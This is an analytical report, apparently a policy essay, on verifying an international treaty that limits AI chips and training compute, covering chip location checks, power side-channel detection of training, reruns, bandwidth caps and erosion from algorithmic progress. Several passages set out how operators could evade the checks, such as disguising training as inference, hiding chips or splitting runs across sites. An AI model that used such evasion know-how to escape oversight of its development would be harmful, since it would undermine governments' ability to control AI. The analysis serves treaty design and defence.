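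Koopmanschap and Barten explain why satellites and power data fail to reveal small data centres. A facility with ten thousand H100s needs about 10 megawatts, seven of them for the chips alone, and usually removes the heat with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. A facility with a thousand H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

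In the available test, an automatic classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Power use is also little help in finding small sites, because a hundred H100s use about 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts. By one estimate, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. MIRI's draft lets inspectors make at most 20 surprise visits a year to suspected sites in any one country, which is too few to check that many sites.

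The smallest facility that outsiders can reliably find has about 10,000 H100-equivalents, more than 600 times MIRI's limit of 16. In about a day, such a facility could complete a training run that MIRI wants to ban. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a determined state might hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. Their detection threshold of 10,000 rests on one analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find considerably smaller facilities. Still, the gap is so large that enforcing MIRI's limit would depend mostly on people telling the truth or reporting those who don't.

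The existing proposals mostly neglect the problem of hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found much more about controlling chips in monitored facilities than about finding hidden ones. Two list no way to find hidden chips, including the Pause Button proposal, which Koopmanschap co-wrote.

### Checking that declared chips stay put

Once a chip is on a register, inspectors need to know that nobody has moved it. The table shows how Avellar and Grunewald rate six methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls.

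| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Fairly established | Low | Not invasive |
| Visiting the site | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | Fairly established | Medium | Fairly invasive, during setup only |
| Live video tours that an auditor directs | Fairly established | Medium | Fairly invasive |
| Asking owners to send in random chips | New | High | Fairly invasive |
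| Timing a chip's reply to a signal | New | High | Not invasive |

Site visits are the obvious way to check where chips are, but they are expensive, and people can fake what inspectors see. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they showed inspectors dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers after the real ones had gone to China. Inspectors can make this harder by checking that machines work and verifying chips' identities electronically. Video is cheaper than a visit, but AI can now generate a convincing live feed, so auditors would ask staff to do unpredictable things on camera.

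In a system of random return requests, the government picks serial numbers at random from a register and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who has secretly sold 10 percent of its chips has a 90 percent chance of being able to produce any one requested chip, but only about a 4 percent chance (0.9<sup>30</sup>) of producing all of them if thirty are requested. Thirty requests would therefore catch this owner about 96 percent of the time, provided that embassy staff could recognize a swapped serial number or a replica.

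Signal timing can check a chip's location without a visit. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key that lets it prove its identity. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only its key could have produced. The server measures how long this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

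Suppose that a company declares some chips in Singapore, and one of them answers a landmark server there in 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in empty space, and the signal had to go both ways:

maximum distance = 300 km per ms × 4 ms ÷ 2 = 600 km.

Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, so the realistic maximum distance is 400 kilometres. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A signal would need at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back in empty space, and 26 through fibre, so the chip is not in Shenzhen.

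A slow reply proves much less. If the reply took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a congested network. The method can therefore clear an honest owner, but it can only raise suspicion that a chip has been moved.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A signal in fibre covers that distance and back in a third of a millisecond, so small network delays affect the result. Twenty miles is precise enough to tell Singapore from China, which is what export controls mostly require, but not to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across a narrow strait, or one building from the next. MIRI's treaty would require identifying the building where the chips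 are.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for a company of Nvidia's size. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. The software works only while a chip is installed and online, so it would not detect thefts from a ship or a warehouse. Someone who controls the network or a landmark server can also distort the measurements. More landmarks near high-risk countries and a register that ties each chip to one site would help.

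Scher and colleagues are less enthusiastic about tracking through chip software, which they rate as only partly useful, and only for clusters of about a hundred chips or fewer, because owners could refuse to install the update and current chips probably couldn't withstand an attack by a capable state. The two assessments differ mainly because the researchers are considering different opponents. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, and a method can do that even if some people evade it, while Scher and colleagues are considering a treaty between rivals, which has to work against governments.

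Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining methods. Signal timing would run all the time, and anomalies would lead to a video check or a visit. Even the best combination would cover only declared chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, learned this in Iraq, where it concentrated on declared facilities in the 1980s and missed a secret weapons programme.

### What governments and Nvidia do now

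The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency responsible for export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress to give the bureau $450 million for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald don't expect to be enough. They therefore want chip exporters and independent auditors to do much of the checking.

Congress may soon make some of this compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks on exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him otherwise in private. He recalled their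 reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

As of December 9, 2026, the Act is not law. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the bill on December 8. According to a Swedish news report, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026), the text includes the Act, and the bill still has to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers. Congress has passed a defence bill every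 year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances look good.

The Act may change less than its name suggests. The version that Newsroom America described in November would allow site inspections or a company's own declarations instead of signals from the chip. If the Commerce Department accepted declarations alone, the United States would have better documents but no independent check on where the chips are. The Act also covers only exports, while a treaty would have to include chips in American data centres and those that China makes for itself.

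Nvidia has acted before any law required it to. On November 30, it said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The software combines server data with signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes (2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). That is a useful trial, but it amounts to about half a percent of Epoch AI's worldwide count.

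Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expressed regret and told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

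The admission leaves little doubt that smuggling happens, but it doesn't show how much. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They don't explain how they arrived at this range, which spans a factor of ten, so it is best treated as a rough guess. Even 100,000 chips would be enough to build 6,250 clusters at MIRI's limit, or one cluster that could complete a forbidden training run in about three hours. Any treaty would begin with these chips already missing from the sales records.

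Chinese companies can also use American chips without smuggling them. In his opening statement at the hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers rent advanced chips over the internet from data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The Commerce Department had restricted this practice two weeks earlier. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rule, which took effect on November 19. Overseas data centres now need a licence to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance.

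Points are calculated from a chip's speed and number format, much as in MIRI's draft. An H100 counts for almost 16,000 points, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That many could train a model past MIRI's ceiling in a little over two weeks. Location checks would not detect the training, because the chips would stay in the data centre where their owner declared them.

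## Checking what chips are used for

Chip-use verification means checking what kind of work a chip is doing. MIRI's draft treaty needs it because the treaty would let monitored data centres keep running existing models. A data centre could use the same chips to train a new model, and a location check would not detect the switch.

Under the draft, inspectors would continuously check how chips are used at every declared site, using methods that the treaty's technical body would choose and update. Where those methods couldn't rule out forbidden training, operators would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Nobody runs such a complete system today, though researchers tested parts of one on real hardware in 2026.

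### From one scheme to six layers

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* set out an early scheme for checking training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. Owners would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would later rerun parts of it to check that the records led to the snapshots. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could train on chips outside the system. The scheme relies heavily on chips being hard to tamper with, since an owner who could alter a chip's software could also alter its snapshots.

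To avoid relying on any single device, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks: features inside the chip, devices that copy network traffic, sensors for power and other physical signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. A fully developed layer could verify compliance alone, and using several together would compensate for failures in individual layers.

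They also list four ways an operator can cheat. It can lie about its declared work, declare forbidden work and hope nobody notices, do extra work on declared chips, or use chips that inspectors don't know about. A sensible cheat would pick the easiest, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest check.

Their design is meant to catch violations that use thousands of chips for months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would do about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training. Checks that work well at that scale could still miss a smaller run that MIRI wants to stop.

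Harack, Trager and colleagues make more pessimistic assumptions in the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*. They assume that developers can spread training across small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military uses. Under these conditions, they conclude that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

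Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, are more optimistic and see no technological hurdle to monitoring or restricting chips at the data-centre level. But they include kill switches and slower connections among these measures, and it is much easier to stop a rival's data centre from working than to find out what it is computing while it runs.

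### Inspectors and cameras

Inspectors and cameras are the most familiar method, and both are available now. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that every American nuclear power plant has two resident government inspectors, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

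Inspectors at a data centre would count chips, look for new cables and check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. They would also decide whether to allow the medium-sized training runs that need approval. The developer would give them its code and supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list.

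Inspectors can't see what chips are computing, because a rack looks the same whatever it is doing. They mainly help by protecting the other checks, since a power meter is useless if the operator can secretly run a cable around it. At sensitive sites, such as military ones, the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors.

### Power, heat and network traffic

In a large training run, the chips compute together, exchange results, update the model and start again, often about once a second. Their power use rises while they compute and falls while they communicate. Chips that answer users' questions have no such shared cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

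Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether an outsider could tell what a chip was being used for. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, the H100's successor. From five-second recordings, their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models not in its training data. The clearest sign was the brief step in which training updates the model's parameters.

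The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. They tested detection software on each disguise after training it on the other three. The software caught three of the four disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the hardest one only 48 to 88 percent of the time, but an extra rule that checked for the step where training updates the model's weights raised this to at least 98 percent.

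Chips already measure their own power use and temperature. In 2026, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari used such readings to identify training with 98 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 43 percent when the training was disguised in the way hardest to detect. Gargiulo and Kulp's more basic concern is that the operator's own software collects these readings and could falsify them. An outside probe avoids this problem but requires giving inspectors physical access.

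Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the approach by recording only the permitted work on an H200 and flagging anything that differed from it. The software caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

This method could fail if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the permitted work, because the software may later treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would need tight control of the chip during the recording to prevent this. Each of the two experiments also used only one chip, and Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than any leading model.

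A meter on a building's main power supply would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to test whether such a meter could detect training. From at least two readings a second, they detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows. A day has 288 such windows, so an honest site would cause about three false alarms a day.

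Judging a whole day's readings together cut the false-alarm rate to one in a thousand. At that setting, the best disguise found in the study escaped detection up to 13 percent of the time, and in small-scale tests it made training take roughly two to four times as much computation. The result is encouraging, but nobody has yet repeated it at a real data centre. The meter also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm would trigger a false alarm.

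Heat is mostly a cross-check on electricity use, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Network traffic is more informative. Baker and colleagues suggest devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Each side would have to vet these devices, because they could also be used to steal its data.

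Harack and colleagues think that engineers could build and deploy outside devices in as little as several months of focused work. That seems plausible for power meters, but it is optimistic for network taps, because Baker and colleagues list developing suitable taps and reliably interpreting their data as unsolved research problems.

### Declaring work and rerunning a sample

Outside measurements are easier to interpret if the operator must first declare what the chips are doing. For inference, the declaration would identify the model and record its inputs and outputs. For training, it would include the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model. Cloud companies already keep some of this information, such as chip-hours and network layout, for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore rates billing records as usable now, though each company's records cover only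 its own chips.

Inspectors would pick declared jobs at random, run them again on chips they trust and compare the results. If 2 percent of an operator's declared jobs were false, rerunning 200 randomly chosen jobs would give inspectors about a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>) of picking at least one false job. Small rounding differences add up, so even honest results may not match exactly, and inspectors would have to decide how much difference to accept. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might also forge results that pass a simple rerun. Detecting these would require further tests.

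No company will want to give its model to a rival government's inspectors, so Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard. When a job runs, trusted hardware calculates a short code from the job's data, called a cryptographic commitment. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it will no longer match if the data is changed. If inspectors later choose that job, the operator sends the encrypted data to the neutral data centre. Computers there confirm that the data matches the code, check it against the rules and release only the verdict.

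This data centre doesn't exist, though some of the technology for it does. Several chipmakers offer or have announced confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run a computation on private data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group, to run confidential safety tests on AI models.

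Rerunning declared work can show that it is real, but can't reveal work that the operator never declared. Power readings help detect undeclared work, but they aren't enough on their own. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found from measurements on Nvidia's A100 that total power use could not rule out hidden work as large as the chip's entire declared capacity. Adding reruns and other restrictions could cut the possible hidden work to about 6 percent. At a site with 10,000 H100s, 6 percent would still be enough to pass MIRI's ceiling within three weeks.

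### Slower links between chips

Inspectors could have less need to check what chips were doing if the hardware made large-scale training impractical. Training needs far more communication than inference. In a simple training setup, servers exchange an update for every parameter at every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes. A 25-gigabit-per-second connection would take 64 seconds to send this, so a step that normally takes about a second would take over a minute. In inference, by contrast, a page of text answering a user's question is only a few kilobytes.

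For this reason, MIRI's draft would let the technical body restrict the connections between chips. The connections inside a server would have to stay fast, because a large model may need several chips to run. Slow links between servers would in effect turn a site with 10,000 H100s into 1,250 separate eight-chip servers, each needing four years to reach the banned level. If the site used linked racks of 72 newer chips, each rack could reach it in about ten weeks.

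Inspectors can check cables and switches fairly easily, so slower links could be among the first methods available. Barnett and colleagues rate chips built only for inference as less ready, needing significant further work. Slower links would hamper any permitted work that needs fast communication, and they would protect less if developers learn to train with less communication, as Harack and colleagues assume they will.

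### Reports, licences and off-switches inside the chip

The most precise information would come from the chip itself. A chip with secure boot runs only system software that an approved party has signed. That software could issue a certificate for each job that lists the model, code and data the chip used. Baker and colleagues say that a limited version already exists as open-source software. Inspectors would also need proof that an operator hadn't left out any certificates.

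A chip could also meter its work. In one design, the chip has an allowance of computation that shrinks as it is used, and a regulator can grant more. The design would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together, the blocks would use at most half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. H100s already contain counters for operations and network traffic, but chip designers made them to find faults, and an operator could tamper with them through the chip's firmware.

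Licences go beyond reporting to enforcement. A licensed chip would slow down or stop unless it regularly received a signed message confirming that its owner was following the rules. Licences would therefore work even on chips that inspectors couldn't find, as long as the chips had the feature when they left the factory. MIRI's draft would also allow the treaty's governing council to remotely turn off chips whose compliance nobody could verify.

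None of this is close to ready for a treaty between rivals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the features, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. On that estimate, a project that began now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and colleagues expect mechanisms that could withstand capable governments to take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could add these to existing chips in one or two more years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

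The main objection is that current chips aren't secure enough. In 2020, a graduate student broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable security features. Manufacturers often can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, based on Baker and colleagues' figures. Governments would also distrust each other's chips, because no one can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

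*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* replies that the security features don't have to be unbreakable. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals that are easy to break but hard to break without leaving a trace, and chips could work similarly. This is a good reply for chips that inspectors visit, but not for chips they never see again. Baker and colleagues prefer to put at least some of the checks in separate devices, which engineers can design for security instead of speed.

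Chipmakers, including Nvidia, reject remote disabling as a security hole. A hacker or hostile government that gained a regulator's access could also turn off chips, perhaps thousands at once. Baker and colleagues take this risk seriously and mention designs in which several parties must approve a shutdown. Licences could also be designed to show inspectors which chips were running without letting them block the chips' use.

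The objection is convincing for ordinary commercial chips, and the safeguards reduce the risk but don't remove it. A treaty may not need remote disabling at declared sites because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, the operator of a monitored facility can cut the power to all its chips from one place. Remote disabling would matter mainly for smuggled or hidden chips and for deterring countries from leaving the treaty.

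### An example: a declared inference centre

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s that runs an old chatbot and does no training. Inspectors would find 1,250 servers with serial numbers that match the register. Power use would follow customer demand, without a steady rhythm. Short messages would pass in and out, and if inspectors regenerated a random sample of the declared answers, the results would be nearly the same. The table shows some ways the company could break the rules.

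| What the company does | What it declares | What would probably reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 500 chips elsewhere | All 10,000 are present | Counting chips; seals and cameras |
| Trains a new model on 1,000 chips | Those chips run the chatbot | Rerunning jobs; power and traffic |
| Trains a new model on 1,000 chips | Those chips are idle | Power and traffic |
| Runs a newer, forbidden model | It runs the old chatbot | Rerunning jobs |
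| Trains above the permitted limit | The training run itself | Reading the declaration |
| Has the old chatbot do banned research | Ordinary use of the chatbot | Reading questions and answers |

A thousand H100s would reach MIRI's ceiling in 12 days. If the company invents chatbot records to account for those chips, about a tenth of its declared jobs are false, and inspectors who rerun 50 would have a 99.5 percent chance of exposing at least one false job. If it says the chips are idle, inspectors have nothing to rerun and rely on the outside measurements.

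The meter on the main supply might not be enough here, because the training uses only a tenth of the chips. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the training run took up 90 percent of the AI power, and honest sites also had smaller runs in the background. Inspectors would need sensors on individual racks or servers.

Sensors that close to the chips would bring a different problem, which is false alarms. Kimpson's one false alarm in 8.8 hours came from a single chip, and at the same rate 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. One alarm is too little data to estimate the rate reliably, but either the rate would clearly have to be much lower or alarms would have to trigger an automatic rerun instead of a visit.

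### When training looks like inference

Most of these checks rely on telling training from inference, and reinforcement learning blurs that distinction. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the successful approaches more likely. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which is inference. A site that did only this part would look much like the chatbot centre, and it could manage with fairly slow links. Scher and colleagues limit their claim about bandwidth to the algorithms of 2025. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson tested reinforcement learning in their hardware experiments, so their results don't show whether the checks would work on it.

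The checks would still catch some hidden reinforcement learning. The training eventually changes the model, and a changed model gives different answers, so a rerun with the declared version would expose the switch. If the update happened at another site, the new parameters would have to come back over the network. For a large model they could be hundreds of gigabytes, which a check on network traffic could detect. But neither check would catch a site that ran an old model as declared and passed its answers to someone else as training material.

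To catch that, inspectors would have to look at what the model was asked and what it answered, which would intrude on users' privacy. They would face the same problem if an existing model did forbidden AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests running automatic filters over all questions, answers and tool use. Many AI companies already filter for other forbidden uses, so adding AI research would be fairly easy, but proving to outside inspectors that the filters covered everything would be much harder.

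Scher and colleagues agree that policing inference is much harder than detecting the training of a new model. They thought policing inference was less urgent because the models of August 2025 didn't seem capable enough to contribute much to superintelligence. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, which suggests that this assumption no longer holds.

MIRI's draft requires the operator to switch the chips off if inspectors can no longer tell permitted inference from forbidden work. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fallback reliable even if every other check fails, because inspectors can easily confirm that a building has no power. But switching the chips off would also stop the useful work that chip-use verification is meant to protect, such as chatbots and medical research.

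## What would weaken a regime over time

A chip treaty sets fixed limits, such as MIRI's 16 H100s and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. These limits work only while a dangerous AI system requires more computing power than they allow, but the computing power needed to reach any given level of capability keeps falling.

### The same model from fewer chips

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Scher and colleagues conclude that the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor also shrinks threefold a year.

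Suppose that a dangerous system would take 100,000 H100s today. MIRI's draft leaves up to sixteen unmonitored, which is 6,250 times fewer. At a threefold gain each year, the time until sixteen are enough is:

years = log 6,250 ÷ log 3 ≈ 8

At a quarter of that pace, the number of chips needed would fall by about 24 percent a year, and the same decline would take about 32 years. Satellites would become inadequate much sooner, because outsiders can reliably find only facilities with about 10,000 chips or more. The number needed would fall to that level in about two years, or eight at the slower pace.

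This calculation assumes that the pace stays constant, that chips get no faster and that improvements work as well on small clusters as on large ones. The starting figure of 100,000 is also a guess. The calculation also assumes that the training run always takes the same time, say three months. At the threefold pace, someone willing to train for two years would finish hardly any earlier, because waiting for better algorithms works about as well as starting early. At the slower pace, they would finish after about 26 years instead of 32.

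The training ceiling has the same problem. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as MIRI would allow. If the computation needed to train an equally good model fell to a third each year, a developer could have trained one within the ceiling by about April 2026.

Most newer estimates are higher than threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. Ho's newer best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is tenfold for all training, with an 80 percent range of two- to fiftyfold.

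MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls over time. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with the least computation. The median line showed a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Individual lines ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which weakens confidence in the method. The post's overall forecast for the following year was a 20-fold drop, with a range of 2 to 200.

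In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called the 60-fold estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also shift some of the computation from training to use. But the critic still forecast that the training compute needed to reach one benchmark level would fall roughly thirteenfold in a year, so both sides thought threefold was too low.

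Catch-up rates probably overstate the danger to a treaty, though. Later developers can train a small model on a large model's answers, which is called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities for 3 percent of the computation. If a treaty works, nobody trains a more capable large model, so later developers have no new one to distill.

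Other research suggests that small clusters benefit less from new algorithms than large ones. Ho's 2024 figures imply a 22,000-fold total gain over eleven years. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small models to measure each one's contribution, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Most of the remainder seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger: the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

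Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* also examines a public competition to train a small model as fast as possible on eight H100s. Efficiency improved only about 1.6-fold a year with the data held fixed, or about 2.2-fold when better use of data is counted. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly finds that efficiency at a fixed small scale doubles about every 13 months, almost entirely because of the transformer.

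The table repeats the calculation for four of these estimates.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Years from 100,000 chips to 16 | Years at a quarter of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models | 1.6-fold | 19 | 74 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 8 | 32 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 4 | 15 |
| MIRI, catching up | 20-fold | 3 | 12 |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks because it describes training runs of around 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, which eight H100s can finish in about two minutes. Sixteen chips running for two years could do a million times as much computation, and Gundlach and colleagues would expect much larger gains at that scale. Threefold is a reasonable middle figure, but negotiators shouldn't count on a limit lasting eight years, because credible estimates range from three to nineteen.

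### If computing power stopped growing

A treaty would also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and experiments need chips.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to estimate how much. They measure progress by "time horizon", which is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's computing power also grew exponentially over that period. In their model, algorithms eventually improve at this rate:

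growth rate of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of computing power for experiments

Here λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Both are constants, so if computing power grows half as fast, algorithms and time horizons also improve half as fast. If computing power stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

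Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI agents would then first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80 percent of the time seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Results from two families of published models were broadly consistent with the theory, though Whitfill and colleagues call this evidence limited. Their most important assumption is that chips, not researchers, hold back progress, which rules out AI researchers speeding up progress on existing hardware.

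The AI Futures Model forecasts when AI will automate AI research, and it includes researchers' work as well as chips. One of its developers ran it with no growth in computing power for training or experiments after the start of 2027. In that run, an automated coder (AI that can take over the programming at a leading AI company) arrived in 2039 instead of 2030, so progress from 2027 ran at about a quarter of the normal pace, as in the 32-year illustration. Superintelligence then took more than five more years, instead of sixteen months.

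The length of the delay in this model depends heavily on when the freeze starts. When the developer stopped growth at the start of 2029 instead, the automated coder arrived in March 2031, only about a year late. A freeze stops companies from adding chips but lets them keep existing ones, and by 2029 they would already have most of what they needed. The nine-year delay would require a worldwide freeze within weeks of December 2026, which no government is proposing.

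MIRI's treaty would go further than a freeze by also forbidding large training runs and some research. Gundlach and colleagues give another reason to expect a cap to work. The most valuable improvements can look modest in small experiments, so researchers without large clusters might overlook them.

Others expect scarcity to make researchers more inventive. The usual example is DeepSeek, which built its models while American export controls limited its access to chips. Its engineers found a more efficient way for a model to relate words to each other, improved a design that uses only part of the model for each word, and trained the model to predict several words at once. DeepSeek's R1 model then matched OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* presumes it did so at a fraction of the development cost.

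DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI presents DeepSeek's techniques as part of the normal trend, in which the cost of developing models falls by a factor of three each year. DeepSeek also had far more than sixteen chips. A more persuasive argument is that companies have neglected cheaper methods because buying chips was easier. Chipmakers, for example, put several processing cores on one chip only once they could no longer make a single core much faster. A training cap might have a similar effect on AI research, but there is no good measurement of its size.

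### Sudden jumps

Progress is less steady than an average rate suggests. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of progress in one step. If a regime had lasted six years at the threefold pace, a dangerous system would need 137 chips. Another jump like the transformer would reduce that to 19 as soon as the method became known.

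Reasoning models, a more recent jump, improved performance as much as the transformer had on at least some benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and projects that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. A treaty that lowered its limits on a schedule based on the old trend would have fallen behind within a year or two.

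Sudden jumps in progress are especially dangerous for a regime because they give little warning. If progress were steady, governments would see a limit becoming too loose and could lower it. An unexpected discovery might leave thousands of small clusters above the new danger level before officials had heard of the discovery.

An entirely different approach to AI would be even worse for a regime. Today's systems all rely on deep learning, which adjusts large networks of numbers to fit data. Scher and colleagues think that other approaches would probably need far less computing power, and concede that their treaty would not survive if one succeeded. They would extend the research restrictions to any approach that looked promising, but this would work only if someone recognized its promise in time.

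### Training across many sites

A developer could also evade a limit on cluster size by splitting a training run among many small sites. This is difficult because ordinary training needs constant communication between machines, but some methods exchange updates less often. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers reported one called DiLoCo, in which eight groups of machines trained separately for long stretches and then merged their results. On small models, it worked about as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication.

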